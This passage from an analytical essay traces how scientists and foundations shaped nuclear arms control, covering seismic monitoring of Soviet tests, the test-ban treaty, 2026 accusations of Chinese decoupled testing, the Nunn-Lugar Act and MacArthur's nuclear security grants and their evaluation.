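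The Soviet Union might have copied the plan. One of the heads of its missile industry had already proposed putting interceptors in orbit. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had built high-powered lasers, took part in government reviews of such ideas and in 1983 set up a committee of Soviet scientists to work with Americans. The committee's studies, led by the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, advised against building a Soviet equivalent because countermeasures would cost far less, for the same reasons that had made warheads cheaper than interceptors in the 1960s. Evangelista quotes Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, who told the committee in Moscow in April 1985 that Americans would no longer support the shield if both sides were cutting their missiles.

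Soviet leaders followed only part of the advice. In May 1987 they launched an 80-tonne prototype of an orbiting laser station, which fell into the Pacific. They never built a full equivalent, but the country was short of money and might not have built one whatever its scientists said. Its leaders already disliked the cost, and the scientists probably helped them resist the missile industry.

### Hiding a test, and catching one

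On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused. His officials said that the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and that nobody could verify a ban. The Livermore laboratory also wanted to test an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that was supposed to shoot down missiles.

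The argument about verification went back to 1959, when Albert Latter of RAND worked out how to muffle a test. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the blast pushes on the walls more gently and the waves are weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling. Opponents of a ban said that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, so that a 30-kiloton test would look like one of 100 tons. When the United States tried it in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966, the signal fell by a factor of about 70. A country that cheated would also need a cavity with a volume proportional to the bomb's yield, and would have to dispose of the rock without being detected by satellite.

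By the 1980s seismologists could also make better use of high-frequency vibrations. In an earthquake, the slip of rock along a fault takes time to spread. An explosion starts almost at a point and is over much faster, so a small one puts a larger share of its energy into high frequencies than an earthquake of similar size. Cavities muffle high frequencies less than low ones, and there is less natural noise to hide them. On 14 September 1979 a group of Norwegian instruments recorded a distant earthquake at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations per second. In the band from 3.2 to 5.2, a tall, narrow spike from a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan stood out. However, rock absorbs high frequencies over long distances, so the method works best with stations near the test site, which for Soviet tests meant stations on Soviet soil.

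Supporters of a ban could still be too confident. Russian sources later put the number of underground explosions at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, at 343 between 1961 and 1989. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, in *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes*, found descriptions of only 282 in the open technical literature. Most of the other 61 were presumably small. There were also false alarms, such as on 1 August 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium, when the ground shook near the Soviet test site in the Arctic, where earthquakes are rare. Data from stations in the region did not settle the cause, but data from distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith, in *Geosciences*.

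### Private stations at Semipalatinsk

Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), three physicists who took part, give the fullest recent account of what happened next in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They recall a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 at which Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. He said that it needed nobody's permission, and that worried individuals and organisations could pay for it. Cochran had a similar idea independently. He worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group better known for suing polluters.

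Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov sought his government's permission before signing the agreement of 28 May, under which the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences would run three seismic stations around each country's main test site. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. Within days they had installed what the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. The permanent instruments went into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and the NRDC expected them to detect explosions of a few tons.

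The project was the largest the NRDC had ever undertaken. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives an estimated cost of $2.4 million for the first year but does not name donors. The Soviet side built the stations. The Reagan administration was divided. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public, while other officials quietly helped. The instruments got export permits quickly because the NRDC's chairman had friends in the government. But Soviet seismologists who wanted to choose sites in Nevada had trouble getting visas, because officials first wanted them to watch an American test and a demonstration of the government's own method of measuring explosions. They did not reach Nevada until 1988.

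The stations detected no Soviet tests in 1986 because the Soviet Union conducted none. Their main effect was to show that Moscow would let foreigners in. Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram on the floor of the House, and on 8 August the House passed its first binding moratorium, voting to cut off funding for all but the smallest tests during 1987 if the Soviet Union also held back. According to the NRDC, moderates such as Les Aspin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, took the stations as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification might have changed. The House had already passed a non-binding call for test-ban talks in February, before the agreement to set up the stations, so the stations probably strengthened existing support. House negotiators dropped the moratorium in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland, and the Soviet Union resumed testing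 in February 1987.

The seismologists had a more practical effect on an older treaty. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had never approved the treaty, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The accusation arose partly because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs seismic waves that the cold, old rock under Kazakhstan lets through, which made a Soviet test look bigger from a distance than an American one of the same size. In September 1987 the joint team set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to measure how well the rock carried the waves.

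In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its nuclear tests, using seismic waves and a cable in a nearby shaft. The results agreed well enough for both to ratify the treaty in 1990. Gronlund thinks it is no overstatement to say that a few scientists were responsible. That seems to give them too much credit, because Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a demonstration of the cable method in April 1986, a month before the Moscow workshop.

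### The Black Sea and other visits

Velikhov kept inviting Americans to places that the Pentagon had described as threats. In 1987 three members of the House toured a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its inland location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the visitors concluded that it was built to warn of an attack and could not direct a defence against missiles. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to demolish the radar. At Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, where the Pentagon had reported part of a secret Soviet missile defence, visitors found only weak lasers.

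The boldest visit, in July 1989, became known as the Black Sea experiment. The Soviet government wanted an arms treaty to cover American cruise missiles at sea, but American negotiators said that no outsider could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. On 5 July Velikhov borrowed the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for a day of measurements. One of its launchers held a nuclear-armed missile. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead's plutonium at a distance of 70 metres, and Cochran and a colleague measured the warhead's gamma rays aboard the ship with an American detector.

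The experiment weakened the technical objection but did not produce a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush unilaterally withdrew nuclear cruise missiles from American ships, without verification, after a failed coup in Moscow made him worry about the safety of Soviet weapons. Later workshops by the same scientists helped start the American purchase of Russian bomb-grade uranium.

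### Why the tests stopped

The Soviet Union stopped testing largely for domestic reasons. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from a test at Semipalatinsk, and the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a mass movement to close the site. Gorbachev's policy of openness had made such a protest possible. The country tested 16 times in 1988, seven times in 1989 and once in 1990, in the Arctic, and it has not tested since.

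In 1992, after Russia and France had stopped testing, Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more after that, and required negotiations for a complete ban. Bush disliked it, but it was part of a spending bill that also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, a state he needed in that year's election, and he signed it in October. The last American test had taken place on 23 September.

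Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran write that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" in the House, and they have an obvious interest in thinking so. Judging by the dates, their project seems to have played a smaller role. Gorbachev began his moratorium before any American seismologist arrived, and the stations needed his approval. The law came six years after the House vote, by which time the United States had no Soviet arsenal to race against. It would very likely have passed within a year or two even if the NRDC had never gone to Kazakhstan.

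The project may have mattered more for inspections. In September 1986, two months after the seismologists arrived, the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises, and it later accepted much more intrusive checks on missiles. The seismologists gave Gorbachev a harmless first step toward allowing inspections, but he may have accepted the later ones for the same reasons he admitted the seismologists, rather than because of the project.

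Protest worked mainly through Congress. Evangelista observes that scientists had privileged access to leaders in Moscow because Soviet officials respected them, whereas in Washington they competed with other groups and popular activism mattered more. The freeze movement did not directly stop any weapons, but it left dozens of legislators ready to vote against tests once Velikhov and Cochran had given them a technical answer on verification. Gorbachev also watched the movement and, according to von Hippel, regarded Western protesters as allies and the military-industrial complexes of both countries as monsters. Gorbachev clearly had more influence than either the protesters or the scientists. Protest probably came second, since the scientists would have found few listeners in Congress without it.

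### The laboratories' second price

In 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium, but the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon still wanted permission for small tests under any treaty. Warheads contain plutonium, explosives and plastics that change with age, and designers said they might need tests to find out whether an old weapon still worked. The laboratories also feared for their future, because physicists who could no longer test weapons would have little reason to stay.

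Clinton offered the weapons laboratories a programme called stockpile stewardship, which would maintain warheads without nuclear explosions and cost about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Los Alamos got an X-ray machine for photographing mock warheads as they imploded, Livermore got the world's largest laser, and all the laboratories got supercomputers. In August 1995 JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists who advise the government, reported that the United States could accept a permanent ban if it kept the right to withdraw in an emergency. That month Clinton chose a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small.

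Both of these concessions went to the laboratories, but the second was much better for supporters of restraint. In 1963 Kennedy let underground tests go on, so the designers could continue the race. Clinton funded machines and salaries that did not depend on nuclear explosions. The laboratories would have received some of this money anyway, since somebody had to maintain the warheads, but they probably would not have received a laser costing billions.

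The negotiations in Geneva had begun in January 1994. France and China carried out more tests during the talks, to worldwide protest. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without the unanimity their rules required, because India objected. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it.

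The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when approval needed 67. Republican leaders had refused to hold hearings for two years, then called a vote at less than two weeks' notice, after Senator Jon Kyl had quietly gathered enough opponents to defeat it. Six former defence secretaries publicly opposed the treaty. The stewardship programme was meant to secure the support of the laboratory directors, but they told senators that they could not guarantee it would work. Kennedy had won over his generals, and the Senate voted on his test ban treaty within two months of signing. Clinton's treaty took three years to reach a vote, and by then the Senate was controlled by a party that distrusted him and had just tried to remove him from office.

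Even so, the treaty has largely worked. Apart from disputed very small explosions, no country except North Korea has tested since 1998, and North Korea last did so in 2017. The laboratories no longer campaign for tests. Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to run the agency that oversees them, told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 that he would not advise testing. The agency has done well without tests. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee backed a budget of $32.76 billion for fiscal 2027, almost $7 billion more than the year before, according to Defense Daily's *Fiscal ‘27 NDAA Advances Out Of HASC, Sets NNSA Spending Cap*.

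### The accusations of 2026

In October 2025 Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is the one that tests warheads, and that it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant testing missiles. His energy secretary soon said that the tests would not be nuclear explosions, but Trump did not rule those out. He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

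The public evidence for a secret Chinese nuclear test in 2020 is weak. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that China had set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and muffled it by decoupling. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for tests, told NPR that the mixture of seismic waves fitted an explosion, but that one weak signal at a single station could also have come from a natural event (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He estimated that a test would have had a force of some tens of tons of TNT, or up to about a kiloton if it was set off in a large cavity. Yeaw described a single explosion, but the test-ban treaty's organisation reported two tiny events 12 seconds apart and said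 that its data could not determine the cause.

The accusation may still be true. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told NPR that he took it seriously, because satellite pictures show a new tunnel and more housing at Lop Nur, and the US government may have secret intelligence. The government has published no evidence about Russia, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran. Inspectors could visit Lop Nur if the treaty were in force, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The Senate refused to do so in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification, and its refusal has helped make verification harder.

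Resuming nuclear tests would probably help China more than the United States. China has carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese designers would learn more from each new one. Like Matthew Meselson's case against germ weapons, this argument does not require Americans to trust the other side. If China is already testing in secret, though, it is gaining some of that knowledge while the United States holds back.

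So far the United States has responded to the suspected Chinese tests mostly with talks and work on detection. In September 2026 Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been questioning China in confidential talks. On 30 September the agency that runs the laboratories set off chemical explosives in a cavity 300 metres under Nevada. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the purpose was to learn to detect the kind of muffled tests China is accused of conducting. The next month Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called for voluntary monitoring at the old test sites. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) he recalled that private experts had proposed this in 2005 and that some governments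 had dismissed it as premature.

The treaty's organisation is preparing for inspections that it cannot yet carry out. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told Kommersant that its worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories was more than 90 per cent complete. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but still sends data from all 32 of its sites. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said that Moscow would respond proportionately to any American test (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*).

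By late November 2026 the United States had not carried out an explosive nuclear test. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy" and would catch up with the United States within ten years.

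## Foundation money and nuclear danger: the Nunn-Lugar Act and the MacArthur programme

The historian Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) records that three American foundations, Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones, supported the Natural Resources Defense Council's experiments in verifying a test ban. They also funded the less adventurous work of experts who studied nuclear weapons and talked to officials about them. In November 1991 a briefing by one of these experts helped persuade the Senate to change its position within two weeks, and the United States began paying to dismantle Soviet weapons. From 2014 to 2020 MacArthur used the same approach to pursue a far more ambitious goal, spending $100.8 million, but its evaluators saw no clear way to achieve it.

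### Carnegie's grants and the Harvard report

In 1983, the year after David Hamburg became its president, the Carnegie Corporation of New York started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Its grants paid for research on arms control and for meetings between American and Soviet specialists. They also supported conferences at which members of Congress met experts on the Soviet Union, according to Carnegie's *Backgrounder*. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, got to know several of the experts at Carnegie's meetings.

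In 1989, MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. With money from both foundations, John Steinbruner of Brookings, Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford developed what they called cooperative security, in which the two superpowers would open their arsenals to each other and work together to guard and reduce them.

The idea became urgent in August 1991, when hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, began to break up. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were about to become independent states with the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world. *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study by Carter's team at Harvard, explained how the Soviet system for controlling these weapons could fail amid revolution and secession. Warheads, bomb material or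 people who knew how to make bombs might then end up anywhere. The team recommended that the United States pay to help secure the arsenal, but Carter later recalled that they had no audience among people in power.

### Two bills in one month

Shortly after the coup, another participant at a conference in Budapest had invited Nunn to Moscow. Nunn met Gorbachev there and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under central control. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid.

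Nunn and Aspin merged their plans into an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have used Pentagon money to provide food and medicine, move and dismantle weapons, convert arms factories, clean up military sites, and house and retrain officers of the Soviet rocket forces. The White House gave it little support, and many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it around 13 November.

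On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to see Nunn and Lugar, and Carter briefed the senators on the Harvard findings. The senators' aides were already working on a similar plan, and after the meeting Carter stayed behind with three of them to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. Carter and Perry later admitted that some of the support that morning was unrelated to loose warheads, and Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

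The Senate approved the plan 86 to 8, as an amendment to an unrelated bill. Some accounts date the vote to 25 November and others to the 28th, but the earlier date is more likely because the 28th was Thanksgiving. The House agreed by voice vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 12 December. It allowed the Pentagon to spend $500 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

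### What the money removed

By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia would have scrapped some of these without help, since many were old and a 1991 treaty required cuts. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their warheads by 1996, which is harder to imagine happening if nobody had offered to pay for the work.

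The programme also helped with some delicate removals of nuclear material and aircraft. In 1994 the United States took 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs. In 1997 it bought 21 nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from Moldova before another country could.

A separate deal removed far more uranium from weapons use. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in an October 1991 newspaper article that the United States buy Soviet weapons uranium and burn it in power stations. The two governments agreed to this in 1993, and over the next twenty years Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Assuming the same amount of uranium per bomb as for the Kazakh shipment, that was enough for roughly 17,000 to 25,000 bombs.

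Both schemes gave money to people who might otherwise have objected. The Pentagon hired American contractors to move Soviet warheads, and the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia helped to secure the storage sites. In March 1992 Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Afterwards the senators got Congress to add housing for Soviet missile officers who were losing their jobs. Payments to people in a rival state who had benefited from its weapons programme are rare in the history of arms control. Perry and Carter later ran the programme from the Pentagon, Perry as defence secretary.

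### Would it have passed anyway?

Soskis thinks foundation money mainly helped the law pass sooner. Nunn already had the idea and his staff knew the subject, so a similar law might have passed without any foundation, but almost certainly not so fast. He argues that in a collapsing state, the delay could have left some weapons unsecured. He also credits the Harvard study with winning over other senators, perhaps including Lugar. He could not establish how much of the study went into the text of the law, or whether the Harvard team could have done its research without grants.

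The Nunn-Aspin amendment failed without the briefings, and a similar bill passed with them two weeks later. This is weaker evidence for the briefings' effect than some accounts suggest, because other things also changed in those two weeks. The second bill concentrated on weapons and had a prominent Republican sponsor, and the Soviet Union was closer to collapse.

Soviet visitors also made the case. Sara Kutchesfahani, in a 2010 doctoral thesis that Soskis excerpts, gives them much more weight than the foundations do. Four of them, including Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, came to Washington between late October and 15 November. Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and buildings to store and dismantle its warheads, and asked them outright for help. An American arms control expert told Kutchesfahani that none of it would have happened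 without the Russians. She argues that the visitors also taught senators to see the money as national security instead of charity. Soskis is unconvinced by that point because American researchers were already saying the same thing.

Kutchesfahani's dates suggest that the visitors alone could not win enough support. Mikhailov made his appeal around 24 October, and Nunn and Aspin still had to withdraw their amendment three weeks later. But Carter might have failed too if senators had doubted that Moscow would accept the help.

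Nearly everyone who tells this story took part in it or paid for it, so their accounts deserve some scepticism. Congress passed a larger aid package for the former Soviet states in October 1992, which suggests that without the foundations, aid would have been delayed by months rather than years. Those months may also have mattered less than Soskis fears. The former Soviet army had moved its short-range nuclear weapons back to Russia by mid-1992, before the American programme had spent much. The early vote probably did more to help remove the long-range missiles from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, because it gave American negotiators money to offer from the start. Even a modest share of the credit for their removal would justify what Carnegie spent.

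### MacArthur's bet on nuclear material

The MacArthur Foundation had given some $460 million to nuclear security over three decades before it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes meant to transform a field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* gives the programme's goal as eliminating the world's stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can make a nuclear bomb. The number of warheads had fallen from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to about 16,000 by 2015, but governments had kept enough material for tens of thousands more.

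Between October 2014 and June 2020 the MacArthur Foundation made 228 grants to 88 organisations, most of them American. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the foundation's theory of change, the steps by which it expected the grants to work. Grants would pay for policy research, unofficial talks and training, so that officials would know more and keep in touch with their counterparts abroad. By 2025 this would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime", the treaties, rules and habits that restrain states. A stable regime would let governments negotiate an agreement by 2030 to stop making bomb material and get rid of what they had. Each step depended on the one before, and the foundation controlled only the first, the funding. Other grantees would meanwhile work on reactor fuel and nuclear waste, reducing stocks country by country.

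After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation put more money into protecting existing treaties. It expected mainly to slow their decline, but kept its methods and final goal. In its timetable, it assumed that if a president friendly to arms control won in 2020, stabilising the regime would take the whole term.

MacArthur had hired ORS Impact, a consultancy, to evaluate the programme. Its team interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other donors, and analysed what members of Congress said in public about nuclear weapons. A partner organisation scored legislators' records over six Congresses. The design had no comparison group, and Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the grants was hard to isolate. They looked for claims that several kinds of evidence supported, and asked whether each gain slowed a decline, kept things as they were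 or improved them. MacArthur paid for the study, which makes the unfavourable findings more believable than the favourable ones.

### What the evaluators found

The grantees did well at the first step, producing many credible proposals that reached senior congressional staff. One grantee said that legislators had copied its language into law. MacArthur also helped to pay for 18 fellows in congressional offices. In the 2019–2020 Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. That figure probably overstates the fellowships' effect, since senators who cared about nuclear weapons had more reason to want a fellow. The evaluators were unsure whether House members who hosted fellows would have acted differently without them.

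Most members of Congress paid little attention to nuclear issues, which made up less than 1 per cent of members' public statements from 2016 to 2019. The number who regularly discussed these issues online rose from 17 to 27, but most of that group took positions the MacArthur programme opposed. Some officials complained that grantees did not understand what motivates legislators, or offered advice at the wrong point in the congressional calendar.

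In the executive branch, grantees had good contacts at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, but little influence on Trump and his closest aides, who made the decisions that counted. During the programme the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. One grantee defended the work on Iran by saying a slow death for the deal was better than a quick one. Grantees also kept unofficial talks going with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans, sometimes passing on questions from the US government. A representative of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, asked for one of the dialogues with Russia. But official talks did not become any more productive.

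The clearest gains came where a government was already making up its mind about nuclear material.

| Decision | What grantees did | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The United States closed an unfinished plant in South Carolina for turning weapons plutonium into reactor fuel (2018) | Argued for years that the plant was risky and that other means of disposal existed | The expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion; Congress soon funded work on bomb cores at the same site |
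| Congress paid for research on submarine reactors that do not need weapons-usable uranium (from 2016) | Proposed the research as a first step and briefed legislators | Only $5 million a year at first and $10 million in 2019; naval officials resisted |
| Japan acknowledged that it should reduce its plutonium stock (2018) | Pressed both governments as a 30-year nuclear agreement with the United States came up for renegotiation | Japan still planned to extract more plutonium from spent fuel |
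| Finland began testing tamper-proof digital records for buried nuclear waste | Helped the Finnish regulator to develop the method | A pilot project, in a country with no nuclear weapons |

Officials and congressional staff confirmed in interviews that grantees had influenced the American and Japanese decisions. But the South Carolina project, at twenty times its original estimate, would have had many other opponents. The later funding for bomb cores also shows how quickly a site can get a new nuclear mission after losing an old one.

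These gains were too small to affect world stocks of nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, a change smaller than the margin of error, while plutonium rose from about 505 to 520 tonnes. Gienapp and colleagues found no link between the grants and these totals. They also saw no "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 or a global agreement by 2030. A proposed treaty to end production of bomb material had stalled at the United Nations, and grantees had no obvious way to revive it.

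The evaluators blamed both the political climate and the programme's design for its shortcomings. They concluded that civil society can offer advice and host talks but can seldom create an opening when leaders do not want one. The foundation had also spread its grants over many subjects without explaining how better-informed officials would lead to different decisions by leaders. MacArthur's website gives a generous reading of the evaluation, saying it found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons".

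### Why 1991 was easier

In both cases foundations paid respected experts to advise officials, so the method does not explain why the results differed. In 1991 the experts met two powerful senators who were already looking for a plan and had only days before Congress went home. The 1991 plan needed one vote in each house and the president's signature, while MacArthur's needed agreement among all the states that held bomb material, including several that were adding to their stocks.

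The opposition was also weaker in 1991. Opponents of Nunn-Lugar disliked foreign aid, and their objection lost most of its force once Carter had convinced them that the money would protect Americans. The act didn't threaten any American service's weapons or any contractor's orders. MacArthur's grantees faced an administration that distrusted negotiated limits in general, as well as bodies defending their own interests, such as the navy, which was defending its reactors.

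Above all, the rival government wanted the policy. The breakup of the Soviet arsenal frightened Moscow at least as much as Washington, and the United States was offering to pay. In the worked example at the start, a leader needs to be fairly confident that the rival will hold back. Mikhailov gave senators that confidence by asking for help dismantling his own country's warheads. Advocates rarely have such an ally, because in most races each government wants to keep what it has.

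However, a willing rival is not enough if the American president is reluctant. The New START treaty on long-range nuclear forces, signed in 2010, was due to expire in February 2021. Russia had offered to extend it without conditions, and MacArthur's grantees wanted the same, but the Trump administration held back. The grantees' arguments did not change when Joe Biden became president, but he agreed to a five-year extension within two weeks of taking office.

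### MacArthur leaves

By then the foundation had decided to leave the field. Its board reviewed the programme in late 2020, and the evaluation was one of several documents it considered, according to the MacArthur Foundation. In early 2021 the foundation announced a last round of grants, worth $30 million over three years. Nuclear weapons were not singled out, since Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reported that all four of the foundation's Big Bets had ended or were winding down by the middle of the decade. Still, MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) says that the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned and "at a sensitive moment". The timing is hard to reconcile with the programme's own reasoning, because MacArthur had expected to need the full term of a friendlier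 president and announced its departure as that term was beginning.

Estimates of the loss vary. Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) reports that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which some $15 million came from MacArthur. *Philanthropy and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2022), by Adam Thomson and Paul Ingram of the European Leadership Network, puts MacArthur's share at around 60 per cent. On either estimate, private funding is tiny compared with the $63.4 billion a year that Toma gives for US government spending on nuclear forces.

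Toma, who had worked with nuclear donors for years, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". In *‘A big blow’* (2021), a letter to his supporters, John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote about the loss "with considerable urgency". The evidence since then is thin but suggests a milder outcome. By 2024 nearly half of the ten core organisations that MacArthur supported to the end had found some replacement money. Most still doubted they could carry on as before, and a couple thought they or the field were in crisis. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts left altogether, so Toma's prediction remains untested.

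### Leaving, or keeping experts ready

Donors have good reasons to leave a field when governments stop listening. The money can do more elsewhere, and the evaluators doubted that continuing the same work would achieve MacArthur's goal. Thomson and Ingram suspect donors also worry that outsiders can influence only Western governments, that nobody can measure the results, and that many of the proposed projects would produce discussion but little action. Toma wants donors to stay, but she admits that some keep favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough money to survive but too little to achieve anything.

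Donors can also fail to notice that a political opportunity has passed. The Hewlett Foundation spent $24.7 million on 128 nuclear grants between 2008 and 2014. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) found that the foundation kept American ratification of the test-ban treaty as a target even after insiders had stopped expecting the Senate to consider it.

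In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon argued that donors should keep funding work on nuclear danger. He wrote that large problems "resist eradication" and need constant management, so every year without a nuclear disaster is a success for the donors who fund that work. He is right that the problem will outlast any five-year programme. But his measure of success would justify almost any grant, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether experts prevented a war or nobody was about to start one.

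A better argument from Nunn-Lugar is that political opportunities can arise faster than anyone can train an expert. Hamburg could put Carter in front of two senators within a week of the first bill's failure because Carnegie had been building up the field for eight years. New START is a similar example. Rose Gottemoeller ran the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate think tank, from 2006 to 2008, where she planned the next round of arms cuts. In 2009 she joined the Obama administration and became its chief negotiator for the treaty. Hewlett then used grants to help organise the campaign for Senate approval. ORS Impact calls that campaign a key factor in the treaty's approval, though not the only one, and found that the same network of groups later worked on the nuclear talks with Iran.

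Donors also have to pay for the years between opportunities to influence policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group of experts costs $2 million a year and an opportunity comes once a decade, so the donor spends $20 million per opportunity. If having the group ready raises the chance of a good decision by 5 percentage points, each additional good decision costs $400 million. That would be a fair price for something like Nunn-Lugar but a terrible one for a pilot project on nuclear waste. At MacArthur's $15 million a year, the same 5 points would bring the cost to $3 billion. The larger programme would have to raise the chance by 37.5 points to match the small group's cost per additional good decision.

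This favours keeping a modest core of people through the bad years and saving most of the money for the good ones. Toma discusses a version of this called patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their funds until the money can have more effect, though she thought the years after MacArthur's announcement were a time to spend. It is hard to tell a good year from a bad one at the time. On 14 November 1991, with the Nunn-Aspin amendment just withdrawn, a sensible donor might have concluded, wrongly, that Congress would do nothing about Soviet warheads that year.

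Donors that leave the field can at least do so gradually. Other funders told ORS Impact that Hewlett's exit was abrupt and caught them off guard. MacArthur gave nearly three years' notice and put $12.8 million of its final grants into flexible support for the core organisations.

### New money and the end of New START

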